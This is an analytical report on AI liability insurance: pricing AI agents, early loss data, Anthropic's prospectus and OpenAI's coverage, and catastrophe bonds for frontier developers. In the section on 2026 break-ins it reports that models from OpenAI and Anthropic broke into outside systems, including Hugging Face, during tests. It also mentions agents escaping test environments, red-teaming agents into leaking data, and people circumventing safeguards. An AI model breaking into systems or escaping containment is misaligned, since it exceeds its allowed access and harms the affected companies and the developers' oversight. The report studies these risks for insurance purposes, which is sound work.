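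Armilla's policies pay up to $25 million per customer. AIUC's pay up to $50 million, which is the highest limit on the market according to Allen. Testudo, which launched in January 2026, sells claims-made cover, so its premiums don't account for lawsuits filed after the policy period ends. AXA XL doesn't cover companies that only use an outside service such as ChatGPT, which is how most businesses use AI.

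Other sellers have entered the market during 2026. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for smaller businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. The cyber insurer Coalition began covering reputational harm from deepfakes in December 2025, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. A year later it announced additions that confirm and widen its AI cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026).

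Armilla is a managing general agent, which designs, prices and sells policies while other companies put up the money. Its backers are Chaucer and Axis Capital, both of which operate at Lloyd's. Armilla therefore has less to lose from a pricing mistake than its backers do, though they can withdraw if they dislike the results. Backers are also selective about whose prices they accept. Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring an AI insurance start-up while Claude 3.5 was current, gave up partly because they couldn't find a reinsurer to back them, which they estimated normally takes 6 to 24 months.

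Sellers advertise coverage limits but generally not premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the current products expensive and often narrow. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI. The survey measures what customers might pay, not what insurers charge or how likely insurers think a claim is. The calculations that Denenberg and Wood made for reactors can't be repeated for AI without a premium.

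### How an insurer might price one AI agent

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes how insurers should price these policies. Suppose a bank wants to insure an agent that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds.

The insurer first asks what the agent can do without human approval, who at the bank manages AI risk, and whether the bank records near misses. An auditor then checks the answers against a standard. AIUC requires its customers to be certified under its own standard, AIUC-1, which calls for safeguards such as filters that check the agent's answers against source documents. Outside evaluators repeat the technical tests every quarter. This is an improvement on the cyber insurer's annual questionnaire. However, AIUC-1 contains no controls for the company that built the underlying model.

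In performance evaluations, testers put the agent through simulated customer conversations and count its mistakes. In red teaming, they try to trick it into leaking data or sending money to the wrong person, which gives an idea of how bad a failure could be. If several agents work together, testers may also corrupt one agent's output to see whether the others spread the error.

The insurer then combines the results in a formula:

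Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − margin)

Severity is the cost of an average mistake, probability is the chance of a mistake in any one conversation, and exposure is the number of conversations. The next three factors adjust for the agent's safeguards, the customer's industry, and the risk that one cause will affect many customers at once.

In an example with invented numbers, the bank's agent holds a million conversations a year and makes a costly mistake in 1 of every 10,000. Each mistake costs the bank $500, so expected losses are $50,000 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for the financial sector and 1.25 for accumulation, which gives $75,000. If the insurer's margin is 25% of the premium, the premium is $100,000.

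The bank supplies the answers, the logs and access to the agent, and the evaluators supply the test results. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that developers of the underlying models supply data on how much each customer uses them. This data would be more informative than the bank's revenue, but the insurer would then depend on the developer for part of its evidence.

The tests work well for frequent mistakes. About 30,000 simulated conversations without an error would be enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. But suppose each conversation also has a 1 in 10 million chance of a failure costing $5 million. That adds $500,000 a year to expected losses, ten times as much as all the ordinary mistakes. Ruling it out with the same confidence would take about 30 million conversations without such a failure. Red teaming might show that the failure is possible,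 but not how often it will happen.

The accumulation factor multiplies the ordinary losses, so if the bank halved its refund mistakes, the charge for correlated losses would halve too, even though the underlying model would be just as likely to fail at thousands of companies at once. The reactor pools' pricing rule had the same weakness.

Flo and Rudolf had a simpler plan for insuring AI legal work. If experts couldn't distinguish an AI's mistakes from a human lawyer's, the insurer would use the claims history of human lawyers. This avoids guessing what a legal error costs, which, as they point out, depends mostly on the case and on whether the client sues. The resulting estimate might be good for one law firm but could be badly wrong for many firms together, because lawyers at different firms mostly make mistakes independently, while a single model can repeat the same mistake at all of them.

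### The first loss data

Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, but AI isn't among the top 20 causes in insurance claims data. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Allianz attributes this gap to insurers filing many AI losses under cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' liability. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, thinks the confirmed losses are the "tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the figures would look the same if AI had caused little insured harm so far.

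*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, which gives a rough picture of the harm. Deepfakes and copyright suits dominate, and companies that merely use AI barely appear. Criminals make many of the deepfakes, and the best-known copyright suits are against developers. This is a problem for insurers because companies that use AI are the main customers for the new policies. However, Insurance Insider reports that early liability rulings are going against these companies. Both reports can be correct, because a few rulings can matter a great deal even if most lawsuits concern something else.

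Lawsuits also leave out much of the harm from AI. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares a database of about 990 AI incidents with the opinions of US federal courts. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the incidents, and large-scale disinformation and surveillance another 8.5%, but neither category has a clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance make up 15% of the incidents and under 5% of the opinions. Many disputes end in settlements or state courts, so the gap between incidents and lawsuits may be smaller than these figures suggest. Still, liability premiums will mainly reflect harms that lead to legal claims.

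Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025. Testudo, which sells cover against such lawsuits, helped produce the figure. The count is cumulative, so it can't fall, and it doesn't include the cost of the suits. Claims are also starting to reach ordinary policies. Underwriters who insure lawyers against malpractice report rising losses as the profession adopts AI, according to Snape's *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (2026).

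The average loss is still nearly impossible to estimate. Allen lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so an average of them would mostly reflect that settlement.

### Catastrophes and the new policies

No policy known to be on sale offers substantial cover for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. The highest advertised limit, $50 million, would pay for 0.5% of a $10 billion disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses that come from failures of the underlying model, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models businesses use through APIs. The cover that developers themselves hold is also small compared with catastrophic losses.

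If an AI agent caused an explosion at a chemical plant, the plant's general liability policy could pay injured neighbors' claims unless it had one of the new AI exclusions. If a flaw in that agent caused accidents at a thousand companies, each company's policy might pay. Insurers may therefore carry more of the catastrophic risk from AI in older policies, whose premiums never included it, than in the policies they sell as AI insurance.

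The new premiums mostly measure how reliable an AI product is in ordinary use and how likely its mistakes are to end in a lawsuit. If an insurer charged two banks different premiums for agents that differed only in their underlying model, the gap would be an outside estimate of which model made costlier mistakes. But a lower premium wouldn't necessarily mean the model was safer for the world. A more capable model might make fewer refund mistakes, and so lower the bank's premium, while being much better at helping someone attack the power grid.

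The exclusion for model failures makes even the comparison between banks harder, because an insurer that will not pay when the underlying model fails has less reason to care which model the bank chose. The exclusion may also be hard to enforce, since without detailed logs nobody can tell whether a false answer came from the model or from how the bank set it up.

### Allen's proposals

Allen worries that businesses will avoid AI if they can't insure it, and makes four proposals to widen the market. Abraham and Sharkey, who expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, doubt the market needs much help, because existing policies pay some AI claims. Allen concedes that CFC, Coalition and AIUC started without federal help, but thinks his proposals would make the market mature years sooner.

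Allen first proposes a national database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and a law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory incident data. But insurers cannot calculate a probability from a count of incidents unless they also know how much people use the systems. Allen argues that incident reports are safer to share than reports of software flaws, since an attacker gains little from knowing that an AI invented a medical code. That is true, but a report on how an agent escaped its test environment could be very useful to an attacker, so the incidents most relevant to catastrophes may be the hardest to share.

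Allen's second proposal is that state insurance regulators form a working group with federal agencies. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be, identify the risks that businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each kind of policy covers AI. Lloyd's did something similar for cyber attacks, starting in 2019. Allen accepts that a deadline would lead to some new exclusions. Insurance Insider doubts that the method will work as well for AI, which is harder to separate from the rest of a business. The deadline may be the most useful of Allen's ideas for learning about risk from premiums, because an insurer that openly covers AI has a reason to charge for it.

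Third, Allen says Congress should prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, and introduce it only once there is enough data to design it. He cites a sketch in which private insurers cover about $500 million and the AI industry shares the next tens of billions. He notes that everyone knows where nuclear reactors are, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different places. The law would have to define in advance which failures count as a single event. Allen says an unused backstop would cost nothing. It would require no direct payments, but the promise of one could still make companies less careful, and like the existing backstops it would keep the worst outcomes out of premiums.

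The last proposal is to license independent verification organizations, the private auditors that Weil criticizes because developers would choose and pay them. Connecticut will license up to five in a pilot from July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for Allen's report, as the report discloses. Allen replies to Weil that states would license the auditors, that Connecticut's law and Ohio's bill bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer relying on a check would still have its own money at stake. Licensing helps, but auditors would still have an incentive to please developers in order to be hired again.

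Legal protection for companies that pass a check could also distort premiums. Under Ohio's bill, which was still in committee in August, courts would presume that a company with a valid check was not liable for harms the check covered. An injured person could overcome this presumption only with strong evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct or hid or misstated risks. Suppose an AI product has a 2% chance a year of causing $10 million of harm, and courts would normally hold the company liable every time. The insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year. If the presumption defeats three-quarters of the claims, the expected payout falls to $50,000. An outsider who judged safety by the premium would then think the product four times safer, even if the check hadn't changed it.

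## Insurance held by Anthropic and OpenAI

The highest coverage limit advertised to companies that use AI agents is $50 million. Frontier developers face much larger claims, and they don't publish their insurance policies. Most of what outsiders know about their coverage comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 and press reports about OpenAI from a year earlier.

### Anthropic's warning to shareholders

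Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

Anthropic told investors that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Anthropic also said that a single insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

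This warning concerns how large a loss could be, not how likely it is. Anthropic would have had reason to include it whether it put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, because shareholders find it harder to sue a company for hiding a danger that it disclosed in its prospectus. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*), but it is better evidence of the gap in Anthropic's cover than of the risk itself.

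A company also uses its prospectus to sell shares, which gives it a reason to sound calm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger considerably and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Legal caution creates the opposite incentive, and an outsider can't tell from the wording which had more influence.

### Copyright, customers and directors

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) highlights three more disclosures: a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover, uncapped promises to compensate customers, and the rising cost of insuring directors.

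Anthropic reached the settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement shows that a developer's liabilities can exceed its insurance without any catastrophe. It is weak evidence of how insurers saw the risk, because Anthropic might have bought low coverage limits, or its insurers might have excluded this kind of claim.

Uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay claims against customers, move risk from customers to the developer. If a thousand customers each faced a $5 million claim that Anthropic had promised to pay, Anthropic would owe $5 billion. The customers' insurers would have less reason to charge for that risk, and if Anthropic's policy covered only a few hundred million dollars, most of the risk would not be reflected in any premium.

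Anthropic's terms of service also limit its liability, but the company warned investors that courts might not uphold those limits, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] "AI 사고, 감당 못한다"⋯앤트로픽의 '94쪽 경고'*. An insurer has to price that legal uncertainty. Suppose a contract limits Anthropic's liability to $1 million and a failure does $100 million of harm. If courts always upheld the limit, the insurer would expect to pay $1 million per failure. If courts upheld it four times in five, the insurer would expect to pay $20.8 million, so the premium could rise about 20-fold without any change in the model.

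Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue the people who run a company. It normally costs more once a company goes public, because many more people can then sue over a fall in the share price. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion Anthropic shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. If the share price fell 20% after an AI incident, they would lose nearly $19 billion. Insurers therefore have a reason to consider AI accidents when they price this cover, but only the part of the harm that reaches shareholders.

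This premium could rise because a developer is careful. Anthropic told investors that it may delay or withhold a model for safety reasons and that this could hurt its competitive position. Shareholders could sue over too much caution as well as too little. Suits over too much caution should be harder to win against Anthropic because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects.

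No single premium measures the AI risk of a company like Anthropic. Its undated job advertisement *Head of Insurance & Business Risk* lists directors' and officers', cyber, technology errors and omissions, and property and casualty cover. If a Claude model controlling laboratory equipment injured someone, the claim would probably fall under casualty cover. If an agent made a bad payment for a customer, the claim might fall under errors and omissions. To estimate the company's AI risk, an outsider would need to know how much of several premiums was charged for AI, and the insurers may never have calculated those amounts separately.

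### OpenAI's cover and self-insurance

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged with help from the broker Aon. A person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. OpenAI expected revenue of about $13 billion that year, so even $300 million was only about eight days of revenue.

The upper figure is in line with the catastrophe cover that Trout thinks insurers might offer a frontier developer. But cover for "emerging AI risks" could be mostly for copyright suits and faulty answers. The price would help show which risks insurers had in mind. The premium would be $18 million to $30 million a year at the rates insurers mentioned to Trout, but $0.9 million to $9 million at the usual rates for technology errors and omissions insurance. A premium in the higher range would suggest that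 insurers had at least considered a catastrophe.

The table compares the reported limit with other sums. The figure for Anthropic's revenue comes from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and the one for its cash from Mowshowitz.

| Sum | Amount | $300 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 20% |
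| Policy limit in Trout's narrow mandate | $2 billion | 15% |
| American reactor owners' liability for one accident | $16.3 billion | 1.8% |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.8% |
| Anthropic's cash before its share sale | $131 billion | 0.2% |
| Highest liability cap Trout thought useful | $200 billion | 0.15% |

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims and had discussed forming a captive. OpenAI said at the time that it didn't have a captive. In its advertisement, Anthropic likewise asks for someone who can decide when to insure, self-insure or use captives.

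For companies this rich, self-insurance makes sense for all but the largest losses. If Anthropic thought it had a 1% chance a year of losing $300 million, its expected loss would be $3 million a year. A policy at 6% of the limit would cost $18 million, so bearing the risk itself would save $15 million a year on average. Less than two days of its recent revenue would cover a $300 million loss.

The decision to buy or refuse cover is therefore some evidence of the developer's own view of the risk. A rich company that turns down a policy at 6% probably thinks the chance of a full payout is below 6%. That is a weak bound, and turning down a policy at 0.5% would give a much stronger one. A purchase is harder to interpret, since customers often insist that their suppliers carry insurance. In either case, the decision reflects the developer's own estimate, so it does not give outsiders an independent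 check on that estimate.

Anthropic has enough cash to pay the $2 billion limit in Trout's narrow insurance mandate about 65 times over, so a policy of that size would do little to ensure that its victims are compensated. The stronger reason for the mandate would be to give an outside insurer a financial stake in the risk.

But the cash isn't reserved for victims. Rijo reports that Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing. If a catastrophe did $100 billion of harm and drove away so many customers that Anthropic went bankrupt with its $131 billion unspent, victims could recover everything if they were the only creditors. If suppliers also claimed $300 billion for broken contracts and ranked equally with the victims, each creditor would get about 33 cents on the dollar. Liability insurance would help because it pays the victims and not the suppliers.

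### What an underwriter would need to know

To price one developer's risk, an underwriter would need evidence that mostly sits inside the company.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | The developer, and evaluators it admits | Selected results |
| Records of incidents and near misses | The developer, and sometimes the victims | Cases that somebody discloses |
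| Protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model | The developer and its security contractors | General descriptions |
| Plans for unreleased models | The developer | Occasional announcements |
| Promises to customers | The developer and each customer | Standard terms |

Anthropic's prospectus filled some of these gaps, but not in enough detail for an underwriter to price coverage. Anthropic disclosed that people had circumvented its safeguards, but not how often. According to 정, it also disclosed that it had delayed training its next model by more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of model weights. An underwriter would want to know what weakness justified the delay and whether the new protections had fixed it.

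The information also goes out of date quickly. One week after the first version, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its safety policy. An insurer that had priced a one-year policy from the October text would have lacked this important information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows how much more an outsider can learn with access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Anthropic said it made heavy redactions because the evidence could help other developers move faster.

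An insurer could promise to keep such evidence secret. If it then read the redacted pages and raised its rate from 6% to 8%, the public would learn that the evidence was worrying without seeing any of it. METR's published conclusions already provide some of this information. The insurer would also have money at stake, but outsiders would need to see the rate and rule out other reasons for the increase.

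Anthropic's reason for the redactions also makes it less likely that insurers would get the evidence. An insurer covering Anthropic might also cover its rivals. A policy of several hundred million dollars usually involves a broker, several insurers and their reinsurers, and every company that reads the evidence could leak it. The developer might show it only to the lead insurer, and the others might copy the lead insurer's price. Many companies would then have money at stake on the basis of a single estimate, as happened with the reactor pools.

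Insurers would also have little leverage, because a developer with $131 billion can decline to answer their questions and go without cover. A legal duty to insure would change that, provided the developer couldn't use its own captive insurer or switch to an insurer that asks fewer questions.

If an insurer has no inside access to a developer, its premium could be little more than the developer's own risk estimate with a markup. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, each with a 1% chance a year of using up a $300 million policy. One reports a 1% risk and the other reports 0.5%. An insurer that can't check either figure multiplies the expected loss by five to allow for uncertainty, so it charges the first developer $15 million and the second $7.5 million. The first pays twice as much only because it reported its risk more honestly, yet both premiums look like independent, cautious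 estimates.

An insurer may cancel a policy over false answers, but an estimate of 0.5% could be sincere, and a sincere estimate isn't fraud even if it is optimistic.

An insurer can address this problem by running its own tests or hiring someone else to, if the premium is large enough to pay for them. If 30% of an $18 million premium goes to expenses, the insurer has $5.4 million a year for everything from commissions to inspections, which could pay for a serious evaluation. At the bottom of the usual errors and omissions range, the premium is $900,000 and the same share is $270,000, which is less than the $300,000 to $370,000 salary Anthropic advertised for its head of insurance.

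The advertisement gives another reason for doubt. Anthropic wants the new head of insurance to use Claude throughout the work, "from exposure modeling to renewal preparation", and to help shape how insurers approach AI risk. Both are normal aims for a large insurance buyer. But an insurer that relied on the results would depend on Anthropic for the evidence, the model used to analyze it and the staff who explained it. If the insurer also used Claude for its own analysis, it might repeat any mistakes in Anthropic's.

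### After the 2026 break-ins

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies' systems during tests. These near misses should interest insurers, but their effect on insurance is hard to trace. In their reporting on Anthropic's filing, neither EconoTimes nor 정 connects the incidents with a claim, a higher premium or a new exclusion. Anthropic's directors' cover has become more expensive, but the share sale is a simpler explanation. Verisk confirmed its plans for agent exclusions in the same month that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other. The security chiefs' advice to check how policies define "user" concerned customers' policies, not the price of the developers' cover.

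It is unclear which of a developer's policies would cover such a break-in. Errors and omissions insurance mainly covers claims by clients, and the company whose systems the model entered may not be a client. Standard general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property. Much of a typical cyber policy covers attacks on the policyholder rather than attacks by its own software. Insurers also exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and a court might have to decide whether that exclusion applies when a model chose to break in but nobody at the developer intended it.

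A break-in might also not appear in claims data. If it cost the victim $2 million to investigate and repair, and the developer's deductible was $10 million, the developer would pay the whole bill itself. Any increase in the premium might not come until renewal, and normally only the developer, its broker and its insurers would see it.

A careful insurer should still raise its price after a break-in, even if it paid no claim. For example, an insurer might think a developer's containment is equally likely to be good or poor. Good containment means a 5% chance of a break-in each year and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, while poor containment means 50% and 1%. Before any break-in, the insurer's estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.55%. After one, it should be about 91% sure that the containment is poor, which raises the estimate to about 0.92% and the expected loss by two-thirds.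 If the developer then fixed the weakness and let the insurer verify the repair, the estimate should come back down.

Developers could publish what they paid for the same cover before and after the break-ins, which would let outsiders test whether insurers respond to evidence in this way. If the premiums barely changed, the insurers either already knew about the weakness or weren't paying attention.

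## Catastrophe bonds and the price of the highest layers

The terms of many catastrophe bonds are available to outsiders, unlike the premiums frontier developers pay for insurance. These bonds also come with a published estimate of expected loss, so outsiders can see the loading. A bond that covered a developer's accidents might therefore be easier to interpret than an ordinary liability policy.

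### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of protection against hurricanes. The insurer, known as the sponsor, sets up a separate company to issue a catastrophe bond. A modeling firm simulates thousands of years of storms to estimate the bond's average loss. Investors then pay in $100 million, which the company keeps in safe assets as collateral. If a defined event, called the trigger, happens during the next few years, the sponsor receives some or all of the collateral and the investors lose it. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond matures.

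In the meantime, investors earn a yearly coupon made up of interest on the collateral and the spread, which the sponsor pays for the protection. At the end of July 2026, according to Artemis, a news and data service that covers these bonds, the collateral earned 3.76%, the average spread was 5.53% and the modeled expected loss was 2.50%. On a $100 million bond, investors would collect about $9.3 million a year and expect to lose $2.5 million. Because the collateral equals the most the bond can pay, the spread is also its rate on line.

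Evans (2026) reported in *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* that investors held a record of more than $66 billion in catastrophe bonds by mid-November. Prices have fallen sharply. The average ratio of spread to expected loss was 2.29 for bonds issued in spring 2026, down from 3.14 a year earlier and 4.82 in spring 2023, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). A 6% spread would imply an expected loss of 2.6% at the 2026 ratio but only 1.2% at the 2023 ratio. The ratio also varies with the risk, and some of the safest bonds, with expected losses below 1%, still paid spreads of more than ten times the expected loss.

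The modeled figure could also be wrong. Artemis quotes an investment firm's estimate that actual losses across the market have averaged 0.84% a year, well below what the models predict. The models may overestimate losses, or the worst hurricane may not have happened yet.

### What investors charged for cyber risk

Cyber bonds are probably the best guide to what investors would charge to cover AI risk. The British insurer Beazley sponsored an early one in 2023, with an expected loss of 1.55% and an effective coupon of 14.9%, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *First cyber bond illuminates ILS challenges but next steps in motion*. The Geneva Association found that the first cyber bonds in the standard tradable format paid on average more than eight times their expected loss. Investors wanted only about four times the expected loss to cover volcanoes and meteorites, which are also hard to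 model.

The ratio of spread to expected loss then fell. Beazley's 2024 bonds had an average expected loss of 1.15% and a spread of 12.25%, a ratio of about 10.7. Its next series, issued in December 2025, had 1.39% and 8.83%, a ratio of 6.84 as calculated in Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded*. The modeled risk had risen by about a fifth while the spread had fallen by more than a quarter, so an outsider who inferred the risk from the spread alone would have wrongly concluded that it had fallen.

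The novelty premium on cyber bonds may have fallen because investors grew used to them. AM Best suggests another reason in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*: Beazley and the insurer Chubb had been unusually open with investors about their policies and models. A secretive AI developer might have to pay more than an open one with the same risk.

Existing cyber bonds aren't a good gauge of AI risk. In July 2026 the investment manager Man Group argued that they should withstand the turbulence around Claude Mythos, Anthropic's advanced cybersecurity model, because most pay out only when a single event causes very large losses (Artemis' *Reinsurance linked investment*). If that is right, AI could make ordinary attacks far more common without changing the price of these bonds much.

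### Reti and Weil's AI bonds

In AI Frontiers, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose that frontier developers sponsor their own catastrophe bonds. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent index of its safety practices. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he would probably benefit from such a market.

Reti and Weil assume that the bonds would lose 2% of their collateral in an average year. Investors would want that 2% plus another four to six times as much for the uncertainty, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the collateral a year. Trout would call nearly all of that range exorbitant, but Reti and Weil think a large developer might accept a bill of about $10 million a year. Five developers would then pay $50 million a year, enough for $357 million of collateral at 14% or $500 million at 10%, which is how Reti and Weil arrive at their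 range of $350 million to $500 million.

The 2% is an assumption, so the 10% to 14% calculated from it is not evidence about AI. Assuming 0.2% instead would give 1% to 1.4% by the same formula. The $10 million is also an assumption, based on what developers already spend on safety research and compliance, not on how much harm a catastrophe would do. The price could be evidence only if investors bought the bonds with their own money.

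The implied risk also depends on whether the five developers would share one bond. If they did, and any catastrophe used up all the collateral, an expected loss of 2% would mean that each developer had, on average, a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If each had its own bond with a 2% chance of a total loss, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe would be almost 10% a year.

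Suppose investors did buy an AI bond, and the developer paid 12% a year, not counting the interest on the collateral. The implied expected loss depends on the assumed ratio of that payment to the expected loss. Reti and Weil add their multiple of four to six on top of the expected loss, so it corresponds to an ordinary ratio of five to seven.

| Ratio of spread to expected loss | Source of the ratio | Implied expected loss |
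|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bottom of the ordinary range | 6% |
| 2.29 | Average bond, spring 2026 | 5.2% |
| 5 | Top of the ordinary range, and Reti and Weil's lower figure | 2.4% |
| 6.84 | Beazley's latest cyber bonds | 1.8% |
| 7 | Reti and Weil's higher figure | 1.7% |
| 10.7 | Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds | 1.1% |

The cyber ratios seem the most suitable for a new and poorly understood risk, and they give an estimate of between 1% and 2%. But an AI bond's ratio of spread to expected loss would be hard to trust. Investors in hurricane bonds can compare the spread with a model based on decades of storm data, whereas an AI bond's modeled loss would come from a young firm that depended heavily on the developer for data.

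A coupon that follows the safety index reflects the judgment of whoever runs the index. Investors' own opinion would show in the price they paid for the bond. If a one-year bond promised to repay $100 plus a $12 coupon but sold for $97, buyers would be demanding a return of about 15.5%, which would suggest that they thought the index too lenient.

### Choosing a trigger

A catastrophe bond's price reflects the chance that its trigger will be met, which can be very different from the chance of the harm. In the spring of 2026, 81% of the money raised was for bonds triggered by the sponsor's own losses. Most of the rest was for bonds triggered by estimated industry-wide insurance losses, and about 3% was for those triggered by a physical measurement, such as the strength of an earthquake.

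For AI, Reti and Weil consider triggers based on court awards, on total AI losses across the industry and on measurable events. Court awards would be accurate but slow. An industry total would avoid disputes over whose model was at fault, but each developer would have less reason to be careful. Their example of a measurable event is an AI gaining access, on its own, to more than a certain amount of resources. Depending on the threshold, a bond with this trigger might have paid out when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which was not a catastrophe. It might also pay nothing if a terrorist used a model to help make a weapon. Reti and Weil suggest combining the methods, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides who gets it.

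The closest precedent is a $200 million bond that the Californian utility PG&E sponsored in 2018 to cover its wildfire liability. Artemis calls it the first catastrophe bond to cover an ordinary company's liabilities to third parties. The modeled expected loss was 1.01%. Artemis reported that PG&E first offered investors 6% to 6.5%, but they wanted more because the risk was unfamiliar. That November the Camp Fire broke out in northern California, and brokers marked the bond down heavily even though the authorities might need more than a year to decide who was liable (Artemis' *PG&E's wildfire cat bond marked down for loss, traded at distressed price*). State investigators blamed PG&E's power lines the following May, and the market then expected a total loss.

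One fire can't show that the 1.01% was wrong. But traders recognized a likely loss about six months before the investigators reported, so a bond's price can provide a quick estimate after an accident even if its legal trigger is slow. A fall from $100 to $40 implies a high chance of loss under any reasonable loading. The loading matters much more before an accident, when an estimate would be most useful.

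The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how a payout trigger can defeat a bond's purpose. In *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*, Alloway (2020) describes how the bank raised $320 million from investors in 2017 to send money to poor countries before an outbreak got out of control. The riskier bonds paid 11.5% above a benchmark interest rate and the safer ones 6.9%. For an Ebola payout, the 386-page prospectus required at least 20 deaths in each of two countries within a set period.

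An Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but it didn't spread as the prospectus required, so the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing. Covid-19 had killed nearly 150,000 people before the death rates satisfied a formula for exponential growth. The bonds released $132.5 million in April 2020, more than five weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and the bank did not issue a second series.

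Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely. An AI developer with $10 million to spend would face the same pressure to narrow the trigger, since that is one way to lower the spread. If a catastrophe had a 6% chance a year and the trigger caught only a third of such events, the expected loss would be 2% a year. Treating that figure as the chance of a catastrophe would understate the risk by a factor of three.

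### Losses when AI shares fall

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market much. An AI catastrophe probably would, as Reti and Weil acknowledge, so investors could lose the collateral just as their shares were falling. PG&E's share price dropped by almost 47% when its bond was at risk of losses, according to Artemis (2018), and the pandemic bonds lost money during the Covid-19 crash.

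Investors want a higher spread than the odds alone would justify when a catastrophe would also damage their other holdings. Suppose an investor thinks a catastrophe has a 2% chance and would ruin the rest of her portfolio. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in that year, she would want a 4% spread to break even, before any charge for uncertainty. An outsider who ignored this effect would read the spread as a 4% chance, twice her actual estimate. The size of the effect would change as investors bought or sold AI shares.

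Reti and Weil suggest that investors who buy the bonds could also bet against technology stocks, which would offset some of their loss in a catastrophe. But the bet would lose money whenever the stocks rose, and investors would presumably want a higher spread to compensate.

### What unsold bonds would mean

Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But bonds can also fail to sell for many other reasons.

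In the first half of 2022, sponsors withdrew eight deals, or parts of deals, that were meant to raise more than $500 million. AM Best linked some of these withdrawals to a general rise in prices, according to The Insurer's *Further issuance growth tipped for cat bond market despite price hardening*. Intelligent Insurer (2022) reports that demand for investors' capital was strong and supply was limited. Both explanations could hold even if investors did not think disasters had become more likely.

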